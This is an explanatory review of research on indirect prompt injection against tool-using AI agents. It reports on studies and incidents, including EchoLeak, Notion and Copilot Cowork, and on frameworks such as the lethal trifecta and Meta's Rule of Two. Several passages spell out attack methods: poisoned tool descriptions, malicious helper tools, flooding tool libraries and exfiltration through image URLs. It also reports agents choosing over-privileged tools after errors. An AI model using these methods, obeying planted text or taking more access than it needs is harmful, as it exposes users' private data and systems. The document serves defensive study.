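Some entry points exist only if the harness passes their contents to the model. An MCP server can supply general instructions in a field separate from its tool descriptions. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) describes an attack meant to make agents downgrade their post-quantum security. The attack text succeeded in 40 of 40 runs on each of two models when placed in a tool description, even though the document the agent fetched was harmless. It succeeded in none of 40 when placed in the instructions field, because the harness, OpenAI's Agents SDK, does not pass that field to the model. When the researchers changed the harness to pass it on, the attack succeeded in 40 of 40 runs on both models, so the models had not been resisting it. The researchers also examined the source code of other products and found that many pass the field on, but they did not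 run the attack on them.

The risk also varies between tool outputs. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fixed attack texts in 36 places across three test environments, including source files, data files, emails and application records. An agent based on GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction in a code or data file. Differences in how often the agent opened these files probably explain little of the gap, because for the coding tasks Guo and colleagues used files that the agent had opened in all three of its trial runs without an attack.

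Data files rarely contain instructions, but a README file normally contains them for whoever works on the project, and an agent that ignored them would often do its job badly. Guo and colleagues describe agents as trusting some parts of their environment more than others, and they found that the pattern varies from agent to agent. So even among tool outputs, the effect of the entry point depends on the model. Two coding agents with the same model and the same file-reading tool could face different risks if strangers can edit the documentation in one company's repository but only the data files in the other's.

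### Early and late in a task

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (May 2026), Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks and varied which tool in the sequence returned the planted text. The attack's success rate fell from 60% at the first tool to 0% at the fourth.

| Poisoned output | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent got that far | Followed the text after getting that far |
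|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the decline occurs because the agent read the planted text less often. Every task was designed to need only three tools, so the agent usually finished before reaching a fourth, and often sooner. When asked about the week's meetings, for example, it checked the calendar and answered without opening the contacts tool that held the planted text. In runs where the agent did read the text, compliance also fell, from 67% at the first position to 29% at the third, but these figures come from only 18 and seven runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Rashidi suggests that reading harmless outputs first may anchor the agent in its task, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from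 other explanations.

The same attacks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position. At the first position, though, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, and for the file-deletion tasks it declined or recommended that the user do the work by hand. In the other 11 runs it called at least one tool and did not carry out the attack. The chance that an agent reads the attacker's text therefore depends partly on how readily the model calls tools, as well as on the tools and the attackers. If the deployment had forced Haiku to use its tools every time, it would have been more exposed, and these runs can't establish whether every attack would still have failed.

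Mou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study that included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used tasks that averaged about 16 steps. Attacks worked better when the agent encountered them earlier in the task and when the injected text was near the end of a tool's output. If the timing effect is real, adding a tool that agents call at the start of every task could be riskier than adding one they call at the end.

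### Plain output and structured output

Tools can return the same content in different formats. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives the clearest comparison for web pages, covering 5,200 runs in which 13 models received injected pages in several formats. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% for HTML or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% for the raw server response. The paper suggests that plain text removes the cues that distinguish a planted instruction from the rest of the page. But HTML and raw responses are also much longer, and part of their apparent safety comes from models failing the task because the page didn't fit into their context.

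It isn't always clear which form of delivery works better. Ying and colleagues delivered half of their attacks on the DeepSeek agent as files and half as text. Under their rules, 6.2% of the file attacks and 5.1% of the text attacks fully succeeded, but under their second judge, the rates were 5.4% and 5.2%. Through some channels, text worked better than files.

An experiment on a very small model suggests that the amount of detail in a tool's output may matter too. Zenity Labs, a group that studies the security of AI agents, ran 544 prompts based on InjecAgent on Qwen3-1.7B and described the results in a blog post, *Tools of the Trade*. Attacks succeeded more often through tools that returned a short, simple record, such as a single field of text, than through tools that returned more detail. Each tool carried the same mix of attacks, so stronger attacks on the simple tools can't explain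 the difference.

Zenity Labs then changed the prompt so that the tool's output arrived under its own role label, separate from the assistant's text. Attack success rates fell sharply for all the tools, to 21.9% for those with simple outputs and 9.6% for those with richer ones. The finding is only suggestive, and the researchers don't claim that it generalizes. They also took one successful attack, delivered through a web-browsing tool that returned a single field, and changed small details one at a time. The attack failed when they added a title field or renamed the tool QuoteOfTheDay with its output unchanged, but it still worked when they added a web address.

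## Does adding tools make an agent easier to hijack?

The assistant in the planted-email example had three tools. Suppose the project manager's company also connects it to a web browser, a customer database, a payment system and two dozen other services. The same email may now be more or less dangerous, because adding tools can affect an attack in four ways, not all of which help the attacker.

### Four effects of a longer list

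Every reading tool gives attackers another place to leave text. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attack attempts. If each reading tool the agent calls has a 2% chance of returning text written by an attacker, independently of the others, the chance that the agent reads at least one such text is 2% for one tool, 10% for five and 33% for twenty. A web browser that the agent never opens doesn't add to this risk unless the attacker's text is in the tool's description.

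Action tools give attackers more to misuse, but the risk doesn't rise evenly with each one. The first tool that can send data out makes data theft possible, while a second adds little if nothing was blocking the first. Whether a new tool supplies the missing step in an attack depends on how the tools connect, not just on how many there are.

Adding tools can also protect the user when the attacker has supplied a malicious tool and needs the agent to choose it, because the model has more descriptions to choose from. A model that picked at random would choose the malicious tool half the time from a list of two and 5% of the time from a list of twenty. Real models don't pick at random, and attackers write descriptions that stand out, but more alternatives should still make the attack harder. They may not help against the planted email, whose author wants the agent to use the company's own mail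 tool and can ask for it in the message.

Finally, a model with more tools may choose the wrong one more often. It might then open a poisoned document that the task didn't require. But choosing the wrong tool could also make an attack fail, because the attacker needs the agent to choose the right tool too.

A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) illustrates the effect of action tools. Attacks through tool results succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with the baseline agent. None succeeded when a router (a program that selects tools for each task) showed the agent only about 2.4 tools. The paper calls this result "largely structural" because the tools the attacker wanted to misuse were usually missing. The model was not necessarily better at recognizing attacks. The pilot used one agent and six tasks, and only one style of attack worked.

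### Attacks prepared for a different number of tools

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether the number of tools affects how easily an agent is hijacked. The attacker supplies a malicious tool that poses as a repair utility, and its description recommends using it whenever a certain problem appears, such as corrupted text. The researchers use an automated search to find wording that makes the model bring up the problem in its own reasoning, which then leads it to call the tool. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool at the step where the problem appears.

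Most tests in *SEAL* give the agent two or three tools. In one scenario, a research task on Wikipedia, Zhou and colleagues increased the number to 20. They first used an attack prepared with three tools, then one prepared with larger sets. The agent ran on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows the number of steps, out of a possible six, at which the attack worked.

| Tools available to the agent | Attack prepared with 3 tools | Attack prepared with larger sets |
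|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A tester who had only the attack prepared with three tools would conclude that 20 tools made this agent safe. A better-prepared attack succeeded against the same 20 tools in four of six steps (66.67%), so most of the apparent protection came from preparing the first attack with an outdated set of tools. Competition between tools may explain the remaining decline from six successes to four, but so may chance, because six steps are very few. If the steps were independent trials, even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 40%.

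An attacker may not find it difficult to prepare for the right number of tools. Zhou and colleagues point out that the code of many MCP servers is public, so an attacker can guess an agent's tools from its advertised purpose and run copies of them. With the small toolsets, preparing an attack for the Wikipedia task took two and a half to three hours on one graphics processor. They don't report how long the larger sets took.

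Another of their experiments suggests why clutter might weaken an attack. They ran a simpler version of the attack in a 20-round task, and its success rate fell quickly as the context grew. On Qwen-2.5-7B it failed from the start. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text", the success rate rose to about 90% even in the worst round. The model had earlier failed to call the tool because it overlooked the problem that was supposed to trigger the attack, not out of caution. Extra tool descriptions also lengthen the context and might cause the same oversight, though the experiment did not vary them.

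Preparation also mattered in *ToolTweak* (2025), an attack that repeatedly rewrites a tool's name and description so that agents choose it more often. The tool's selection rate reached about 73% when the attacker could see only their own tool while rewriting, and 81.6% when they could also see the four competing tools.

In *ContextLeak* (August 2026), Jia, Wang and colleagues found a more gradual decline. They trained a language model to write names and descriptions for a malicious tool that collects private information. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to choose the tool and fill in its arguments with the user's request, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools. They trained the attacking model on 800 simulated users, each with three to five harmless tools.

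Attacks aimed at stealing the list of installed tools became less effective as the number of harmless tools increased, though they still worked fairly well with the longest lists. Jia and colleagues give several reasons for the decline, and only the first means that extra tools protect the user. More tools compete with the malicious one, so the agent chooses it less often. But the attacking model had also not been trained on lists as long as ten tools. One of their measures is the share of installed tools that the attacker learns about, which falls if the list grows and the attacker still learns the same number of names. Long tool names can also lower the score, because a partial match earns no credit.

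The attack sometimes worked on a commercial product. Jia and colleagues trained a version of it against an open model, then tried it on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had 20 tools, one of them malicious, and chose the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, it usually passed along most of the information the attacker wanted. The researchers didn't test Claude Code with fewer tools, so we can't tell how much the 22% rate depended on the model's resistance and how much on competition from the other 19 tools.

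### Libraries too large to show the model

An agent connected to thousands of tools can't read all their descriptions. A common solution is to search the tools for each request and show the model a shortlist. The search program converts the request and each tool's description into vectors, then lists the tools whose vectors are closest to the request's. The model sees the same number of tools however many are connected, but an attacker can try to control which ones get onto the list.

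In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) did this by adding many entries to a library, each written to resemble a particular kind of request. If attacker entries take all five places on the shortlist, the model has no legitimate tool to choose. Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on two libraries with ten kinds of request, using one set of requests to prepare the entries and another to test them. The attack counts as successful if the agent selects any of the attacker's tools.

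| | Library of 199 tools | Library of 11,759 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Entries added without a target | 200 | 200 |
| Attack success | 3.8–4.6% | 0.2–1.0% |
| Targeted entries added, on average | 171 | 145 |
| Requests with only attacker tools on the shortlist | 97.2% | 91% |
| Attack success | 99.0–99.6% | 94.6–96.1% |

The larger library diluted the untargeted entries but gave little protection against targeted ones, even though these amounted to only about 1.2% of its original size. With 30 targeted entries in the larger library, attacks succeeded 91% to 93% of the time. Each set of entries covers only one kind of request, so an attacker who wanted to intercept all requests would need many more.

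The choice of model hardly mattered. When Jawad and Brunel had three OpenAI models choose from the shortlist, the success rate varied by at most two percentage points between models for a given number of entries. A model trained to recognize malicious instructions would have found none in these descriptions. It could still protect the user by not calling any tool, but it couldn't find the legitimate one.

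As in *SEAL*, showing the agent more tools mainly hurt an attacker who hadn't expected them. When the attacker prepared for a shortlist of five tools but the agent saw ten, the share of requests with only attacker tools on the shortlist fell from 82% to 52%, and attack success fell from 92% to 80%. When the attacker prepared for ten, using 311 entries instead of 145, the share rose back to 82% and attack success to 90%.

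The attack needs a library that lets anyone publish large numbers of tools. Jawad and Brunel consider this realistic for several public catalogs but not for one that a company vets itself. In a separate test, limiting each publisher to two shortlisted tools cut attack success from 84.8% to 41.4%, although an attacker with several accounts could get around the limit. The added tools did nothing when called, so the experiment shows that an attacker can take over the agent's choice of tools but doesn't measure any theft or damage that might follow.

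A language model that selects the agent's tools can also be vulnerable, so a short list of tools isn't necessarily trustworthy. In the pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP*, a router based on a prompted language model put a malicious tool on the agent's list in all 39 tasks when the tool's description told the router to select it every time. The router never selected the tool when it had either of two milder descriptions.

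### Distractors and wrong choices

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, measured how often a long list of tools leads to mistakes when nobody is attacking. They gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, along with a library of 100 tools. Many of the tools were distractors, such as one that creates a calendar event when the task is to move an existing one. The tools returned prepared results. The table compares different ways of choosing which tools the model sees at each step.

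| Tools shown | Average number per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Best 10 keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Best 5 keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Every tool whose required inputs are known | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 |
| The next tool needed | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Five tools chosen by keyword search gave considerably worse results than 100 tools, which suggests that the length of the list wasn't the main problem. A keyword search can leave out the tool that the task needs and keep several that merely sound relevant. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the filter had access to the current state of the task, the goal, and what each tool required and produced. It could therefore determine the next step itself and show the model only the correct tool, leaving little opportunity to choose a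 wrong one.

The effect of a long tool list also depended on the model. With all 100 tools visible, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks and made 2.62 wrong calls per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task. Both are old models, and the test setting was artificial.

It is uncertain how much these mistakes matter for security. Most were probably harmless, since with the full list the model made 1.25 wrong calls per task, but only 0.03 calls per task that sent, changed, shared or deleted something too early. Babu and Iyer included no malicious text, so their results don't show whether a model that confuses two calendar tools is also more likely to obey a planted instruction. Confusion could even lower the attack success rate, as Debenedetti and colleagues suggested for weak models that accept an attacker's instruction but can't carry it out.

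### Jailbreaks with and without tools

Jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection, but they offer indirect evidence on whether tools make a model easier to manipulate. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested three published methods of jailbreaking through conversation on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests tried to elicit 200 kinds of harmful behavior, first in text alone and then with simulated tools available to the model.

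| Method | Success without tools | Success with tools | Behaviors gained | Behaviors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

The increase for ActorAttack could be chance, because the outcome changed for 74 behaviors but the net gain was only ten. The two decreases are too large to be chance. Dou and Yang suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on a gradual build-up, which tool calls and their results interrupt. They conclude that tool access is not a "scalar risk multiplier", a single factor that raises every risk estimate.

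This evidence comes from one small model and compares tools with no tools, so it can't be used to predict what happens when an agent goes from ten tools to 50. The explanation also doesn't carry over easily to a planted email, which usually has to work in a single reading. And a jailbreak can succeed without tools, but an attacker who wants to steal a file by having an agent send it needs an agent that can send files.

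### Why the count predicts so little

One study, *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi et al., June 2026), came close to measuring how the number of tools affects indirect attacks. Shi and colleagues tripled the number of tools in each AgentDojo environment, to between 33 and 81. But for these larger inventories they report only how long the agent took with their own defense switched on, not how often attacks succeeded. In the Slack environment under attack, for example, the average time per task rose from 27 to 39 seconds.

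Success rates from that test would have been hard to interpret anyway. The defense had already reduced attack success almost to zero with the original tools, which left little room to see an improvement. Shi and colleagues also kept the share of poisoned descriptions constant, so tripling the number of tools tripled the number of poisoned descriptions. An increase in successful attacks could have come from either change.

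In their results for the original inventories, the number of tools predicted vulnerability poorly. They poisoned the descriptions of just under half the tools in each environment and measured how often agents without added defenses carried out the attacker's goal.

| Environment | Number of tools | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 11 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
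| Slack | 11 | 81.0% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| Travel | 24 to 27 | 85.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Workspace | 24 to 27 | 5.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The bank and Slack environments have the same number of tools, yet GPT-4o was about twice as vulnerable in Slack as in the bank, while GPT-4o-mini was about three times as vulnerable in the bank as in Slack. The travel and workspace environments also have nearly the same number of tools, but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 17 times as often in travel. The workspace had the lowest rate for all five models in the study, despite having more than twice as many tools as the bank. The environments differ in their tasks and attacker goals, and each has only 16 to 40 tasks, so the table doesn't show what caused these gaps. Still, an estimate based on the number of tools alone would have been badly wrong.

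Poisoning the descriptions of a few important tools can work better than poisoning those of many rarely used ones. When Shi and colleagues poisoned the descriptions of 34 rarely used tools across the four environments, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 10.31% of tasks. The rate rose to 19.59% when they instead poisoned four important, frequently used tools and added a malicious lookalike of the tool the attacker wanted to misuse. The difference is nine tasks out of 97, so part of it may be chance, and the lookalike may account for some of the rest.

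The number of tools does not predict risk consistently across these results. In *SEAL*, adding tools stopped an unprepared attacker but not a prepared one, while the *ToolFlood* attack worked almost as well in a library 59 times as large. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, removing the tools that the attacker needed reduced the success rate to zero. Adding a tool for sending money gives an attacker a way to steal that adding a calculator does not, even though each raises the tool count by one.

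Most of this evidence also concerns attackers who supply a tool or poison a tool's description. Of these studies, only the six-task pilot reports success rates with different numbers of tools for the more familiar case of a planted email or web page, and it did not vary the kinds of tools separately from their number.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

A better experiment would start with a small set of tools that makes the attack possible, such as a mail reader, a file search and a mail sender. Researchers would then add one kind of tool at a time, keeping the model version, harness, permissions, user tasks and attacker's goal the same.

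| Tools added | Example | What the addition should change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tools | A calculator or unit converter | Only the competition for the model's attention |
| Reading tools | A second mailbox or a web browser | How often the agent reads attacker text |
| Action tools | A payment tool or one that posts publicly | What the attacker can make the agent do |

Researchers would test each kind of tool at several sizes, perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 40 tools, and draw several different sets for each size so that one unusual tool couldn't determine the result. They would record exposure, compliance after exposure, and completed attacks separately, because adding reading tools could increase the number of thefts without changing the model's compliance rate. But if adding only harmless tools changed compliance, a rate measured with a short tool list would not apply to an agent with a longer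 one. To learn whether the extra choices or just the longer context caused the change, researchers would also run the test with the same amount of ordinary text in place of the harmless tools' descriptions.

The agent would also have to read the planted text at the same step each time. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, attacks succeeded less often when the planted text arrived later in the sequence of tools. If extra tools made the agent take a longer path to the same text, a similar drop could be mistaken for an effect of the number of tools available. The researchers could avoid this by keeping the step fixed in some tests.

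Attackers would need the same number of attempts at every inventory size, and the freedom to revise their text for the available tools. The researchers would also run the attack prepared for the smallest inventory, unchanged, at all the other sizes. The difference in success rate between the revised and unchanged attacks would measure how much of any apparent protection depends on the attacker not knowing which tools the agent has. The two columns of the *SEAL* results make the same comparison on a very small scale.

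Attacks that involve malicious tools need a separate series of tests, first adding legitimate tools while the number of malicious ones stays fixed, then adding malicious tools while the number of legitimate ones stays fixed. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) has a useful design for the second part. It places malicious tools beside one legitimate tool and varies whether they copy its name, description and argument format, which gives 12 combinations. It varies the number of malicious tools in a separate experiment, so the effect of closer imitation can't be confused with the effect of more malicious tools.

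The main difficulty would be the number of runs. Distinguishing reliably between success rates of 10% and 15% would take about 700 independent attempts in each condition, compared with the six behind each figure in the *SEAL* table. Testing three kinds of tools at four sizes would take about 8,400 attempts for one model, not counting those the attackers use to revise their texts. That is roughly a third of the attacked runs Nguyen and colleagues carried out for INFUSE, though theirs covered 19 models.

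## Which combinations of tools give an attacker a complete route?

If the project manager's assistant in the planted-email example had no tool for sending email, the hidden paragraph could still get it to find the supply contract, but not to deliver it. Adding an email tool would make delivery possible, while adding ten calculators and unit converters would not. One added tool can therefore matter more than ten others if it completes a route, a series of steps from the attacker's text to the harm.

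### Three ingredients of data theft

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He points out that a mailbox is a perfect source of untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. A mailbox usually holds private data too, so an agent that reads email may need only a way to send data out to have all three. One MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three features by itself. It could read public issues, which any stranger can file. It could also read private repositories and publish what it found there in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

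Software companies usually fix such holes by blocking the agent's ability to send data out. But a user who connects tools from several sources through MCP can recreate the combination, even if each tool is harmless alone. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination. He distrusts filters that stop 95% of attacks, because in web security an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. In later posts, he recommends removing the ability to send data out, since this usually reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

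The trifecta describes what an attack needs but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It leaves out the model's compliance and any safeguard that blocks the action, both of which the four-factor risk formula includes, so two agents with all three features can differ greatly in risk.

It also covers only theft. Suppose an agent reads a public mailbox and can delete company files but cannot send anything out. It lacks one of the three features, yet a planted email could still make it erase the files.

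### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this kind of damage as well. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these in a session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta modeled the rule partly on Chromium's *The Rule of Two*, which tells browser developers not to process untrustworthy inputs with code written in an unsafe programming language and run without a sandbox.

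The file-deleting agent has all three of Meta's properties, because deleting a file changes state. Meta's own example is an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to forward the contents of the inbox. A developer can remove any one property:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | It processes email only from trusted senders | A trusted sender passes on hostile text |
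| B | It works in a test environment without sensitive data | It acts on the attacker's instructions, but on nothing important |
| C | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It gives the user a false summary, or the person approves a bad draft |

Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to calling the combination of A and C safe, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

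Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but a deployer now has to decide which systems count as sensitive before applying it. For example, the vending-machine agent that OpenAI attacked with GPT-Red could change prices and cancel orders. Under Meta's rule, whether that agent needed supervision depends on whether a price list is a sensitive system.

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has removed C. One example is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, reported in May 2026 and described by Willison. The agent could email its user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images stored on outside websites. Opening an email sent those sites a request that could carry data to an attacker. The permission looks harmless because the user is a trusted recipient.

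Meta allows an agent to browse the web and later open internal systems in the same session, as long as it loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to them. Any hostile text from the web stays in the context, where it can distort the agent's work but can't make it send data out. Starting a new session removes the text, unless the agent saved it in a note or file that it reads again.

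### Are people and safeguards good enough to allow all three?

Many useful agents need all three properties, so they rely on Meta's exception for supervised agents. Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings blindly and that approval is impractical for agents working in the background. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the result suggests that a confirmation window is a weak substitute for removing one of the three properties.

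Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, the automated checks that it also used in its July browser tests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and all of them failed.

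If that were right, developers could give agents all three ingredients and rely on the checks. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate for attacks like these below about 0.4%, but this gives little information about other kinds of attack. Later in August, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. Both results can be true, because a safeguard can stop every attack in a fixed collection and still miss a new one. Removing the agent's ability to send data out would limit the damage from either kind of attack.

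### Counting the routes

A simple count shows how quickly combinations accumulate. If an agent has *r* tools that read untrusted content and *s* action tools, any of the first group might deliver the attacker's instruction and any of the second might carry it out. That gives at most

r × s

routes. An agent with four reading tools and three action tools has up to 12.

| Change to the toolset | Reading tools | Action tools | Possible routes |
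|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Add ten calculators | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Add one reading tool | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Add one action tool | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Add one tool that does both | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The tool in the last row adds eight routes. Text it returns can trigger any of the three existing action tools, text from any of the four reading tools can trigger it, and it can supply both steps itself. Such tools are common. In September 2025, the researcher Abi Raghuram reported that the search tool in Notion, a workspace application, accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent put a company's client data into a web address and send it to an attacker through the search tool.

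The count is an upper bound because it treats every pair of tools as usable, and in practice many pairs are harmless. Outsiders may be unable to write anything that a particular tool reads, or an action tool may only set reminders. If outsiders can plant text in the sources of only two of the four reading tools, and only one of the three action tools can send data out, then only two of the 12 possible routes could carry stolen data. Some thefts also need a separate tool to fetch the private data, and if the agent has no such tool, an attacker can't use either route for those thefts.

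Doubling the number of routes also doesn't double the risk. An agent with one route from a public mailbox to an unrestricted mail sender may be at greater risk than an agent with 12 routes that end in calendar reminders. The count is more useful for working out the effect of removing a tool. In the first row of the table, removing one action tool leaves eight routes, and removing all three leaves none.

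### EchoLeak, a route through the chat window

The bound holds only if the count includes every way the agent can read text and every way it can act on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's email and documents, could leak data by a route that would not have appeared in a list of its tools. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could not send email on its own, so an attacker couldn't simply ask it to forward a file.

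The attack began with an email to an employee. Its instructions read like an ordinary business request, which got them past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injections. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot's search could bring the email into the context along with confidential documents. The email's instructions then made Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's application loaded the image automatically, without a click, which sent those details to the attacker.

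Two other protections failed. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed the link format the attack used. A rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production. That is debatable, since Willison lists 14 reports of this kind of attack against commercial products from April 2023 to February 2025.

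In the trifecta, the email was the untrusted content, the documents were the private data, and the image was the means of sending data out. Someone who considered only Copilot's ability to send messages would have found no route for theft, because the data left through the software that displayed the answer. Two companies could therefore use the same model with the same tools, and only the one whose chat window loads outside images would be open to this attack. A deployer counting routes has to include the harness and everything that handles the agent's output.

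### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

The routes described so far use legitimate tools that the deployer installed, but an attacker can create new routes by getting a malicious tool into the agent's toolset. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, studies malicious tools that pose as helpers for other tools. For example, LangChain, a software kit for building agents, has a YouTube search tool that takes input in an unusual format. Li and colleagues wrote a tool that prepares this input, so the agent calls it just before every search. The tool can also copy the user's query or change the search terms.

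They built a scanner that writes such a helper for any target tool, then gives an agent tasks that need the target. The scanner tests whether the agent calls the helper immediately before or after the target, whether the helper can collect the target's data, and whether it can corrupt the target's input or results. They ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and a similar kit, LlamaIndex, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

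| Outcome in at least one of five runs | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent called the malicious helper | 27 | 23 | 50 (75%) |
| Helper collected data | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Helper corrupted data | 22 | 23 | 45 |

The 75% is the share of tools to which a helper could attach itself, not the attack success rate. One success in five runs was enough for a tool to count, and the scanner tried each helper both before and after the target. It also rewrote helpers that did poorly. Still, the attack was reliable for most of the 50 tools, with a median success rate of 100% in both kits when the helper was supposed to run first. Li and colleagues left most of the 281 tools they collected out of the sample because those tools required payment or a complicated setup.

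The results also depended on the model. With the LangChain helpers, agents called the malicious tool before its target 75.2% of the time on GPT-4o, 57.9% on GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% on Llama 4 Scout, all of which are now old models. Li and colleagues attribute Llama's low rate largely to mistakes, such as invalid tool calls, so it doesn't show that the model recognized the attack.

A malicious helper supplies two parts of the trifecta, since its description is untrusted content and its connection to the attacker's server is a way to send data out. Any other tool that handles private data can supply the third. A legitimate tool with no bugs can therefore become part of a route, and reviewing each tool separately could miss the danger. Someone must install the helper first, which Li and colleagues consider realistic because developers often import whole bundles of tools and some public catalogs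 don't check submissions.

Corrupted data can do harm even if the agent has no way to send data to an attacker. In one run, a helper changed a request for Netflix's share price into a request for Nike's. An agent that trades shares could have placed an order based on the wrong price.

### When an agent picks a more powerful tool than it needs

A route exists once the agent has the tools for it, but the agent's choice of tools affects how often it comes close to using that route. Suppose a user asks about tomorrow's meetings, and the agent can answer with either a tool that reads only the calendar or one that searches the whole workspace. If the agent picks the broader tool, it may also bring private files and a planted email into its context, neither of which it needed.

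*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has six tools, three with limited privileges and three with higher privileges, such as administrator access or permission to skip an approval step. Two language models and human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the task. The agent had up to five turns, and its limited tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three limited ones.

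Six of the 11 models chose too powerful a tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rate also varied with the tools and tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate was 46.4% in infrastructure scenarios and 25.4% in coding scenarios.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. The definition is strict here, since a person might also give up on limited tools after two failed. Still, the pattern suggests that an outsider who could make a limited tool return errors might push some agents toward a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because ToolPrivBench has no attacker and its tools and errors are simulated.

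Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from taking more access than it needed. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B improved on a test of harmful agent behavior, with its score falling from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

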